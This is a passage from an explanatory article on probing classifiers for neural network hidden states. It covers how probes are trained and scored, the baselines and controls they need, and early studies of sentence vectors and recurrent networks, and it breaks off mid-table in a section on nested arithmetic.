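# Auxiliary prediction tasks: explaining neural networks by predicting properties from their hidden states

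## What an auxiliary prediction task is and how a probe is trained

An auxiliary prediction task tests what information a neural network's hidden states contain. Hidden states are the vectors a network computes between its input and its output. Researchers collect these vectors, keep the network's weights fixed, and train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from them, such as the length of a sentence or whether its subject is singular or plural. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs it was not trained on, researchers take this as evidence that the vectors contain information about the property.

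The name "auxiliary prediction task" comes from Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), who in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* trained classifiers to predict a sentence's length, words and word order from the vector representing it. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, credits them with making such classifiers a general diagnostic method. Older papers often call a probe a "diagnostic classifier". The word "probe" appears in Alain and Bengio's (2016) study of image classifiers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once, and insisted that the readings must never influence the network.

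Probing is modeled on a method from neuroscience. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that researchers had long trained linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what a person's brain was representing at a given moment. Each point in such a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. In an artificial network, every value can be read exactly, so the values are easy to measure but hard to interpret.

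### The vectors under study

A sequence model is a network that reads or produces a series of items, such as words, one position at a time. Each of its layers turns the vectors it receives into new ones. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state or an activation.

In a recurrent network the hidden state is a running memory. At step $t$ the network combines the previous hidden state with the current word,

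$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

and applies the same function $F$ at every step. Whatever the network retains about earlier words has to fit into that one vector. After the last word, the final hidden state can therefore serve as a vector for the whole sentence.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a separate vector for every position and adds to it layer by layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out a rescaling step, as

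$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (a small network inside the larger one) transforms each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the vector, information from an early layer can remain in it many layers later, whether or not later layers use it.

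In Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, these vectors have between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each question, one per level of the network. The entries have no labels. Training sets them to whatever reduces the network's errors, and a property that matters to a human reader may be a pattern spread over hundreds of entries. Looking at entries one by one doesn't help much, because a single artificial neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, a phenomenon called polysemanticity. Researchers therefore use a second model to search for the pattern.

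### The procedure

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the notation that this account follows. The network has an original task, mapping an input $x$ to an output $y$, which it learned from an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$. The probe has a probing task, mapping a hidden state to a property $z$, and a probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P$ of inputs labelled with that property. In Belinkov's example the network judges whether a text is positive or negative, while the probe predicts parts of speech. An experiment then goes like this:

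1. Take the trained network $f$ and freeze it, so that none of its weights can change.
2. Run every input $x$ in the probing dataset through $f$.
3. Store the hidden state $f_l(x)$ at a chosen layer $l$, next to the label $z$.
4. Train the probe $g$ on one part of these pairs to predict $z$ from $f_l(x)$.
5. Score $g$ on the part it has not seen.
6. Compare the score with a baseline, which is what one could reach without the information under test.

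Researchers store the vectors mostly to save time, since training a probe takes many passes over the data. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through their network, but could read saved results for 6,000 images a second from disk.

The third step also involves choosing which positions in the input to use. Many studies take the last token (a word or piece of a word), because in a language model that reads left to right only the last position has access to the whole input. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tries to detect wrong calls to software tools, uses the last token of the call the model has just written. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) averages over all positions instead. A property can be easy to read at one position and hard to read at another, so a probing result is specific to the place in the network where the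 hidden states were taken.

Splitting the data into training and test sets also requires care. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes many hidden states from each chain of written-out reasoning, and states from the same chain closely resemble each other. A random split would put near-copies of the test examples into the training set, so the study splits by question, and no probe is tested on states from a chain it was trained on.

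A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. If 85% of the labels are the same, a probe can score 85 by ignoring the hidden state and always guessing the most common label. This is the simplest baseline, and it scored 20.1% in the length task of Adi and colleagues. A stricter baseline uses only the text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires the probe in one of its tests to beat a classifier built on word statistics by at least 10 percentage points. Another baseline is a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network. Alain and Bengio did this with images of handwritten digits and found that layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so some of what a probe reads does not come from what the network learned.

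### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state $h$ and adds a constant. For a yes-or-no property it turns this score into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to lower the average of $-\log(\text{probability given to the true label})$, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes the penalty as $\alpha\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ and chooses $\alpha$ using separate development data. For more than two classes, the probe has one row of weights per class and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. Alain and Bengio liked linear probes partly because the fitting problem is convex, so training can't get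 stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a network's hidden states have only two entries, the property to predict is whether a sentence's subject is plural, and the probe has weights $(1,1)$ and no constant term.

| Hidden state | Subject | Score | Probability of "plural" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | plural | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.95 |
| (1, 2) | plural | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.95 |
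| (−1, 0) | singular | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0.27 |
| (0, −2) | singular | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |

If outputs above 0.5 count as plural, the probe gets all four right, with an average loss of 0.134. Doubling the weights to $(2,2)$ lowers the loss to 0.038 without changing any of the decisions, and tripling them lowers it again, which is why a penalty on large weights is useful.

The perfect score is weak evidence, though, because a linear probe can fit most labellings of these four points. There are 16 ways to label them "plural" or "singular", and a straight line can reproduce 14 of them. If the labels had been random, a linear probe with an adjustable constant as well as weights would still have had a 7 in 8 chance of a perfect score. The problem is far worse for real hidden states. If they have 4,096 entries, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 examples, barring unusual arrangements of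 the points. Researchers therefore need to test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. If a fifth sentence with a plural subject had the hidden state $(-2, 1)$, its score would be −1 and the probe would wrongly label it singular. A probe can also do well on new examples by detecting a different property, such as length if all the plural sentences in the dataset are also the long ones. To make it harder for the probe to fit arbitrary labels, researchers often shrink the vectors first. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compresses 2,048 entries to 16, using only the training data to compute the compression.

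The two labellings that defeat the straight line are those that group $(2,1)$ with $(-1,0)$ and $(1,2)$ with $(0,-2)$, the opposite corners of the quadrilateral. A nonlinear probe can handle them. It has at least one hidden layer of its own, and Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the simplest version as

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h)),$$

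where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and the constants are left out for brevity. The extra power costs parameters. On a hidden state of 4,096 entries, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property has 4,097 adjustable numbers, and one with 256 hidden units has more than a million.

### What a probe can predict, and how to score it

The simplest target is a category. For example, Hewitt and Liang's probe predicts which of 45 parts of speech each word is. The natural score is accuracy, the share of correct predictions.

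Targets can also be numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places through Llama-2 and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They used ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the weights. The score here is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \hat z_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always answering with the average $\bar z$. On held-out places around the world, the linear probe reached 0.911 in the largest model and a nonlinear one 0.926. So little gain from so much extra capacity is decent evidence that a weighted sum is enough to read the coordinates.

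Other targets are relations between two positions. In a sentence's dependency tree, a diagram of its grammar, every word except the root has a parent word. Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe predicts the parent of word $i$ by giving each candidate word $j$ the score $h_j^\top A h_i$, where $A$ is a learned matrix, and using the scores to choose a candidate. Hewitt and Manning, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, target the whole tree by looking for a single linear map $B$ such that the squared distance $\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$ matches the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree, for all pairs of words.

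Accuracy is misleading when one answer is rare. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copies a hidden state from a run in which a model reasons step by step into a run in which it answers directly, and uses a probe to predict whether this will correct the answer. For one of the two models, only 17% of these transplants succeed, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate but useless. The study instead reports AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the mix of labels, and AUROC doesn't require a cut-off. In the worked example, both plurals score higher than both singulars, so the AUROC is 1, but it is as uninformative as the accuracy.

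### Auxiliary losses are something else

In machine learning, "auxiliary" also describes an extra task added to help train the network itself. Inception v3, one of the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied, has a second classifier attached partway through, whose errors help adjust the layers below it. A probe can be attached in the same way, but Alain and Bengio block its error signal from flowing back into the network, so training the probe doesn't change the network.

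Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, use both in one study. They trained a model that answers questions about images with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}(h_t, v_t), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The first term rewards right answers, and the second is an auxiliary loss that pulls certain hidden states $h_t$ towards a vector $v_t$ describing the relevant part of the image. After this training, the researchers froze the model and trained linear probes to predict the answer. The probe was 69.1% accurate at the hidden state from which the model produces its answer, but only 32.5% accurate at the hidden state that the auxiliary loss had shaped and that the model feeds back into itself. Closer matches to the image vectors also went with worse answers (a correlation of −0.94, though from only five versions of the training on a single model). The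 probes indicate that training a hidden state towards a target doesn't guarantee that the useful information ends up there.

### From a score to a conclusion

A probe's success at predicting a property suggests that the property is present in the hidden states, and failure suggests that it is absent.

When a linear probe succeeds, it shows that a property is "present" in the hidden state in the sense that a simple model can easily extract it. A hidden state can't contain more information about the world than the input from which the network computed it, but it can make that information easier to extract. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, another image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. They illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same kind of data printed as code. The printout holds more information,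 but only the photograph would let a person see the danger in time to run.

The probe may also contribute knowledge that the network lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a network might represent only which country a place is in. A linear probe could then learn each country's latitude from its training labels and score well by putting every place at the centre of its country. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks, with randomly assigned labels, to gauge how much a probe can memorize. Even if a property is in the hidden state, it may play no part in the output, and only interventions on the running network can settle whether it does.

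When a probe fails to predict a property, this is weaker evidence than it may seem that the hidden states don't encode it. Adi and colleagues assumed that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded, but immediately weakened this to "not encoded in a useful way". Barez and colleagues call it inappropriate to conclude from low accuracy that a property is absent, since the probe may simply be too weak. A probe may also be too flexible for the amount of training data. When Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of news headlines from the smallest Llama-2 model, the linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.564 and the nonlinear one only 0.467. Both probes took the same hidden states as input, and a nonlinear probe of that size can reproduce any linear one exactly, so the nonlinear probe scored lower because its training failed to find information that the hidden states contained.

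## 2016 to 2018: predicting length, words and word order from sentence vectors

In the mid-2010s many researchers wanted to compute a single vector for each sentence and reuse it for any task. A common method was to train two networks together, an encoder that turns the sentence into a vector and a decoder that produces text from that vector, and then keep only the encoder. A much simpler method was to average the vectors of the sentence's words. Researchers compared methods by how well their vectors worked as input for applications, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones.

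How well sentence vectors work in an application doesn't show what they contain, because a system can often do well by relying on something superficial. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) discuss SICK, a popular test of whether a system can tell if one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. A system could identify 86.4% of the contradictory pairs just by checking for a negation, so a good score on SICK is weak evidence that a vector captures what a sentence means. Ettinger et al. proposed probing the vectors for specific information about the sentence instead.

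### Forerunners on word vectors

Researchers had already tried this on vectors for single words. Belinkov names two papers from 2015 as perhaps the first probing studies. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers in seven languages to predict grammatical properties of a word, such as its part of speech, case or tense, from its vector alone. Köhn compared their scores with two reference points. The lower was the score from always guessing the most common class. The upper was the score from giving each word its own most common class, because a word like "put" has the same vector in the present and past tense. The better vectors came close to the upper reference point on every task.

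Köhn also proved that a linear classifier assigns each class a single convex region of the space. If "noun" has the highest score at two points, it also has the highest score at any point between them, because each class's score there is a weighted average of its scores at the two points. High accuracy therefore means that the nouns mostly lie together in one such region.

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used logistic regression to predict facts about countries and cities from the vectors of their names. They took the facts from the database FreeBase and tested the classifier on places it hadn't seen. Its errors were about 30% lower than those of a baseline that always guessed the most common or average value. International calling codes were among the easiest facts to predict. Codes starting with 2 belong to African countries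 and those starting with 4 to western and northern Europe, so a classifier can guess a country's code from its location. The classifier did worse than the baseline on the ISO standard's numeric country codes, which follow a roughly alphabetical order. It was therefore probably detecting location when it predicted calling codes, and the same problem of predicting one property by detecting another soon came up with sentences.

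### Length, words and word order

Adi and colleagues chose length, words and word order because they considered them the most basic properties of a sequence. They took 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia and used 150,000 to train the probes, 25,000 to tune them and 25,000 to test them. They deliberately used only sentences that the encoders had seen in their own training, because they wanted to study the vectors at their best.

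In the length task, the probe receives the sentence vector $\mathbf{s}$ and picks one of eight ranges, from 5–8 words up to 34–70.

In the word-content task, the probe receives $\mathbf{s}$ and the vector $\mathbf{w}$ of a single word, and predicts whether the word occurs in the sentence. Each sentence supplies one positive example, a random word from it, and one negative. When the negatives were random words from the whole corpus, the probes tended to memorize which words were usually positive and which were usually negative, instead of using the sentence vector. Adi and colleagues therefore drew each negative from the words that served as positives for other sentences. The same word is then a positive for some sentences and a negative for others, so the probe has to compare it with the sentence vector.

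In the word-order task, the probe receives $\mathbf{s}$ and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicts which word comes first. Each pair appears in both orders, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The probe has one hidden layer of the same size as its input. A linear probe would be no use for word content. Its score for a sentence and a word would be

$$a\cdot\mathbf{s} + b\cdot\mathbf{w} + c,$$

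and changing the sentence would raise or lower the scores of all words by the same amount. No choice of weights could make "dog" score higher than "cat" for one sentence and lower for another.

Adi and colleagues compared averages of word vectors with the vectors of an auto-encoder, an encoder-decoder pair trained to reproduce its input. The encoder and decoder were both LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep in memory. They trained both methods on a million Wikipedia sentences, with vectors of 100, 300, 500, 750 and 1,000 entries. They probed only the encoder's final state, while other researchers in the same years probed the state after every word.

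When the LSTM vectors had enough dimensions, probes on them predicted length with 82% to 87% accuracy, against the baseline of 20.1%, and word order with up to 91% accuracy. This was not very surprising, because the network was trained to reproduce sentences. Probes on averaged word vectors did surprisingly well, with 45% to 65% accuracy on length and 70% on word order.

Averaged word vectors with 100 or 300 dimensions beat the LSTM on word content by a wide margin, but got worse with more dimensions. For both methods, accuracy fell roughly in line with sentence length, as one would expect if more words have to share the same space. The LSTM's score rose up to 750 dimensions and fell at 1,000, even though the auto-encoder as a whole kept getting better at reproducing sentences, as measured by BLEU, which scores the overlap between two texts. Adi and colleagues suggest that the larger decoder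 had become so good at predicting likely words that the encoder's output carried less information about them. If so, choosing an encoder by how well its decoder performs can lead to a worse encoder.

### Why an average encodes length

Averaging divides by the number of words, yet the averaged vector still carries information about sentence length. Adi and colleagues tested whether this information comes from words typical of long sentences by replacing every word in every sentence with a random one from the dictionary and repeating the length task. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the identity of the words can't be the main cue. They then plotted the norm (magnitude) of the average and found that it shrinks as sentences get longer.

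A short calculation explains why. Treat the $n$ word vectors of a sentence as independent random vectors with mean zero, and let $\sigma^2$ be the expected squared norm of each. The squared norm of their average $\mathbf{s}$ is

$$\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2 = \Big\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}_i\Big\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{i}\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j\Big).$$

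Because the vectors are independent and have mean zero, the expected value of each product $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j$ with $i \neq j$ is zero. Only the first sum is left, with $n$ terms of expected size $\sigma^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2 = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad\text{and the norm is typically about}\qquad \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The word vectors point in different directions, so they partly cancel out, and they cancel more completely when there are more of them. A probe that can compute the norm can therefore estimate the number of words, $n$, as $\sigma^2/\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2$.

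The formula may also explain why the averages didn't do better than 65%. The expected norm shrinks by about 25% from 5 words to 9, but by only 7% from 26 to 30, which random variation between sentences can easily hide. Real word vectors also don't have a mean of exactly zero. If their mean is $\mu$ and their average squared distance from it is $\tau^2$, the expected squared norm is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \tau^2/n$, which levels off for long sentences. Adi and colleagues did observe a stronger relation between length and norm for short sentences.

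So length can be decoded from an average even though nobody trained the average to represent it. Researchers often rescale vectors to a norm of one, which can change the result. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) warns that this rescaling removes any information the norm carries.

### Where the word-order score comes from

Averaging word vectors destroys word order, since "the cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse chased the cat" have the same average. Yet the probe guessed which of two words came first with 70% accuracy. Adi and colleagues suspected that it was using general facts about English, where some words usually come before others whatever the sentence. To test this, they trained and tested the probe on the two word vectors alone, without the sentence vector.

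Withholding the sentence vector lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points for the averages. Nearly all of their apparent success at predicting word order had come from the two words given to the probe, which wasn't visible in the comparison with the 50% baseline. The remaining 3 points may come from the other words in the sentence, which the average does encode and which can make one order more likely than the other. For the LSTM, accuracy dropped a lot, so its vectors do encode the order of words in the particular sentence.

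A second control was to shuffle the words of every sentence and repeat all three tasks with the same encoders. Shuffling doesn't change the average of the word vectors, so the averaged vectors scored the same on length and content. Their word order score fell to chance, because the usual patterns of English no longer helped. The LSTM did about as well as before on all three tasks, with a small drop on word order. Its score on shuffled sentences is better evidence that its vectors encode word order than the original 91%, since a probe can beat 50% on shuffled sentences only by using the sentence vector.

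By contrast, the decoder's BLEU score with 1,000 dimensions fell from 32.5 on normal sentences to 8.2 on shuffled ones. Adi and colleagues concluded that most of the auto-encoder's knowledge of English was in the decoder, which people discard after training. This fits their explanation for the drop in word-content accuracy at 1,000 dimensions, but doesn't prove it.

Shuffling had a different effect on skip-thought, a model trained to produce the sentences before and after the input instead of the input itself. Length accuracy fell from 82.1% to 68.2%, word content from 79.7% to 76.4%, and word order from 81.1% to 76.5%. The loss of general English patterns could explain the drop in word order accuracy, but not the drop in length accuracy. The skip-thought encoder apparently relies on normal English word order in a way that the auto-encoder's doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because Adi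 and colleagues used a ready-made skip-thought model with 4,800 dimensions, trained on a different corpus.

### From word order to who did what

The three tasks test little about meaning, as Adi and colleagues acknowledged. In 2016, Ettinger and colleagues had already tested for meaning by predicting whether the school in a sentence containing the word "school" was doing the action or undergoing it. Logistic regression scored about 48%, no better than chance, on two kinds of averaged word vectors and 91% on skip-thought vectors. But the sentences varied only between active and passive, so a simple rule about word order could have been enough to predict the answer.

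In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) made the test much harder. They wrote a program that generates sentences with known meanings and varied structures, such as "the student that the professor helped was sleeping", and balances the words so that the answer can't be guessed from general patterns of English. As a check, they required averaged word vectors to score at chance on any task that depends on word order. They also replaced the sentence vectors with random ones, and accuracy fell to chance on every task. Adi and colleagues had run a similar check by withholding the sentence vectors.

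On these sentences, averages scored 55.0% on word order, down from 70% in Adi and colleagues' experiment, while four encoders that read words in sequence scored between 86.4% and 93.2%. This supports the conclusion drawn from withholding the sentence vector. The same encoders did poorly when the probe had to predict whether a given noun was the one performing a given verb. Three of them, including two versions of skip-thought, scored 62% to 64%, and the fourth, InferSent, scored 50.1%. Skip-thought's 91% on the school question had depended on the sentences being simple.

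Negation was easier. In sentences with two verbs and one "not", probes on three of the four encoders were at least 96.6% accurate at identifying whether a particular verb was negated, even with adverbs between "not" and the verb. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these encoders attach a negation to the next verb, which works in the test sentences but isn't a full understanding of negation.

### Ten tasks and many encoders

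The computer scientist Raymond Mooney once quipped, with expletives before "sentence" and "vector", that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) set out to measure what information a sentence vector can hold. They objected that two of Adi and colleagues' tasks give the probe word vectors as well as the sentence vector, which makes the results harder to interpret. In all ten of their tasks, the sentence vector is the only input. In the word content task, the probe has to identify which one of 1,000 words the sentence contains.

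The sentences come from a corpus of books, and each task uses 100,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Conneau and colleagues tried to block shortcuts by sampling sentences so that the depth of the grammatical tree didn't correlate with length. For the same reason, no main verb in the tense task appears in both the training and test sets.

The table gives accuracies in percent for always guessing the most common answer, for averaged word vectors, and for one of the better encoders, a network trained to translate English into French.

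| What the probe predicts | Most common answer | Averaged word vectors | Translation encoder | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree, from 5 to 12 | 17.9 | 37.1 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
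| Sequence of main phrases, in 20 classes | 5.0 | 68.1 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

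An automatic parser provides the labels for the grammatical tasks, and the ceiling is the share of these labels that a linguist found correct in a sample of 200 sentences. A probe can score above this ceiling by reproducing the parser's mistakes, or because the small sample makes the ceiling imprecise.

Averaged word vectors do well on tense and number, which Conneau and colleagues attribute to redundancy in ordinary sentences. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb has the same tense as most of the verbs in the sentence. A probe that detected only the prevailing tense would therefore beat the 89.1% in the table without identifying the main verb. Redundancy can't fully explain the result for number, because the subject's number matches the prevailing number in only 75.9% of sentences and the probe on averages scored 82.1%.

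Conneau and colleagues combined three encoder designs with seven training objectives: translation into French, German or Finnish, reproducing the input, writing out its grammatical tree, predicting the next sentence, and judging whether one sentence entails another. Two of the designs were LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions. One used the last state as the sentence vector, and the other, which produced the results in the table, took the largest value of each entry over all positions. Their BLEU scores for translation into French were almost equal, at 27.3 and 27.0, but probes predicted tree depth with 42.4% accuracy from the last state and 51.7% from the maximum. On the replaced-word task, accuracy was 52.0% from the last state and 73.2% from the maximum. Training didn't produce that advantage, because the second network scored 73.3% without any training.

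For the auto-encoder with the better LSTM design, a probe predicted length with 99.1% accuracy but named the right word in only 17.5% of cases. This was the strangest result, because the decoder has to rebuild the sentence from this vector, so the vector must contain a good deal of information about the words. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vector stores this information in a complicated form that their probe couldn't extract. Adi and colleagues had found that auto-encoders did well on word content, but their probe was given a candidate word and only had to accept or reject it. The two studies used "word content" for different properties, and an encoder could do well on one and badly on the other.

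An encoder trained to write out grammatical trees scored very high on the grammatical tasks, for example 95.1% on the subject's number, against a ceiling of 88.0%. This is probably an artifact. Its training trees came from the same parser as the probe's labels, so the encoder had learned the parser's errors too.

A linear probe predicted most properties nearly as accurately as a probe with a hidden layer. For the French translation encoder, the hidden layer improved accuracy by more than 3 points only on tree depth, replaced words and swapped clauses. For averaged word vectors, the largest gain was on length, from 54.8% to 66.6%. This fits the explanation based on the norm, which a weighted sum can't compute because $\mathbf{s}$ and $-\mathbf{s}$ have the same norm but their weighted sums have opposite signs. The linear probe's 54.8% must then come from some other cue, possibly the full stop,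 since nearly every sentence has one and its vector has weight $1/n$ in an average of $n$ vectors.

### Probe scores and application scores

Conneau and colleagues also tested the vectors on the kinds of applications researchers had been using to compare them. The encoders trained to judge entailment did best, although probes recovered less grammatical information from their vectors than from those of the translation encoders. With the better LSTM design, the entailment encoder scored 84.5% on the SICK entailment task, compared with 79.3% for the French translation encoder. A probe for the subject's number scored 80.7% on the entailment encoder's vectors and 90.3% on the translation encoder's. Entailment training gave clearly better results on only one probing task, word content, where the scores were 87.3% and 58.3%.

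Across more than 40 sets of sentence vectors, word content was the only probing task whose scores rose with the scores on every application. Vectors from which a probe could easily predict sentence length tended to do worse on most applications. As translation models improved during training, length became harder to predict from their vectors and word content became easier. After word content, the tasks whose scores rose with those on the most applications were detecting a replaced word and detecting swapped clauses, which require the most understanding of the sentence.

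The averaged word vectors make it plausible that the applications depend on word identity, though a correlation across encoders doesn't prove it. These averages contain almost nothing about word order, yet they score higher than the French translation encoder on one of the movie-review tests (78.2% against 76.5%) and on SICK's measure of how related two sentences are (82.0 against 78.8). In their conference presentation, Conneau and colleagues asked whether these applications were the right ones for judging sentence vectors. They also advised against ranking sentence vectors by the probing tasks instead, since a vector can be useful without doing well on them.

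## 2016 to 2018: testing what a recurrent network computes at each step

Researchers can study how a network computes a sentence vector by probing the hidden states it produces along the way. In 2016, they also began to compare these states with the steps of particular procedures that the network might be following.

### Grammar as a by-product of translation

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, tested whether a network picks up English grammar just from learning to translate English. They trained LSTM encoder-decoder pairs on five tasks: translating English into French, translating it into German, copying English sentences, copying scrambled English, and writing out a sentence's grammatical tree. They used logistic regression to predict a sentence's voice (active or passive), tense and sequence of main phrases from the encoder's final state.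 They also predicted each word's part of speech and the smallest phrase containing it from the encoder's state after that word.

Always answering "active" would have been right for about 83% of the sentences. A probe on the copying encoder did no better, while a probe on the French translation encoder reached about 93%. The two encoders had the same design, so the difference must come from their training tasks. A network can copy a passive sentence word by word without representing that it is passive, but it would translate the sentence poorly this way. Shi, Padhi and Knight also found that local information, such as part of speech, tended to be in the lower of the encoder's two layers, and information about the whole sentence in the upper one.

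### Probing every layer

In the same year, Alain and Bengio probed every layer of several image classifiers for the label that the network was trained to predict. On ResNet-50, the probes' error fell with depth, except for a single rise of one percentage point from one block to the next. The training objective only rewards the network for making the classes easy to separate at the last layer, so it doesn't require this steady improvement across the earlier layers.

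Part of the improvement could come from the later probes having more inputs. In ResNet-50, each probe takes one number per channel (a map of one feature across the image) as input, and the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048 with depth. But the error falls from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all have the same number of channels, so the extra inputs can't be the whole explanation.

Probes also revealed a fault that was not visible in the network's outputs. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer classifier for handwritten digits, deliberately making it too deep to train. They then made it trainable by adding a connection that bypassed the first half of the layers. They had wondered whether the bypassed layers would eventually become useful too, but found no useful signal when they probed them.

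This kind of experiment shows at which layer an answer becomes easy to read, but not how the network computes it. To study that, researchers need a hypothesis about the network's intermediate values.

### Networks that learn nested arithmetic

In *Diagnostic Classifiers*, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) tested two such hypotheses on networks that had learned arithmetic. They expanded the work in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017). They were interested in how networks handle language, where phrases contain smaller phrases, but they used arithmetic because it is easy to say exactly what value a network should be holding halfway through a calculation, which nobody can do for an English sentence.

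Their artificial language has 25 words: the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus, and the two brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, as in (10 − (5 + 3)), whose meaning is 2. The network reads one symbol at a time, and a linear output layer computes the answer from the final hidden state.

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), all with hidden states of only 15 entries. A GRU computes a candidate $\tilde h_t$ for its new state and mixes it with the old state:

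$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde h_t.$$

The operator $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network computes the gate $z_t$ from the current symbol and the previous state. An entry of the state stays almost the same when its gate is close to 1, so the state can carry information over many steps.

The training set had 3,000 expressions for each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers). The researchers tested the networks on expressions with up to nine numbers, the longest of which had 33 symbols. Three of the simple networks failed even on new expressions with three numbers, and it was unclear how much structure the other 17 had learned. Most of the GRUs generalized well, with errors that grew slowly with length, and the researchers analysed the best of them.

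They first looked at its 15 entries one by one, a method that produces only hints. Two entries changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting, but the output layer gave hardly any weight to one of them.

### A running total or a stack of partial results

One way to evaluate an expression is recursively, finishing each bracket before using its value. When the procedure reaches an inner bracket, it saves the result so far and the pending operator on a stack, then starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it takes both off the stack and uses the operator to combine the saved result with the bracket's value.

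The other procedure keeps a running total, adding or subtracting each number as it arrives, so it has to track the current sign. A minus flips the sign, a plus leaves it unchanged, and a closing bracket restores the sign that applied when the bracket opened. This "cumulative" procedure also needs a stack, but only for signs.

The table shows both procedures on (8 − (3 + 2)), leaving out the zero that the recursive procedure stores at the outermost bracket.

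| Symbol read | Running total | Sign for the next number | Current partial result | Result and operator on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | + | 0 | |
| 8 | 8 | + | 8 | |
| − | 8 | − | 8 | |
| ( | 8 | − | 0 | 8, − |
| 3 | 5 | − | 3 | 8, − |
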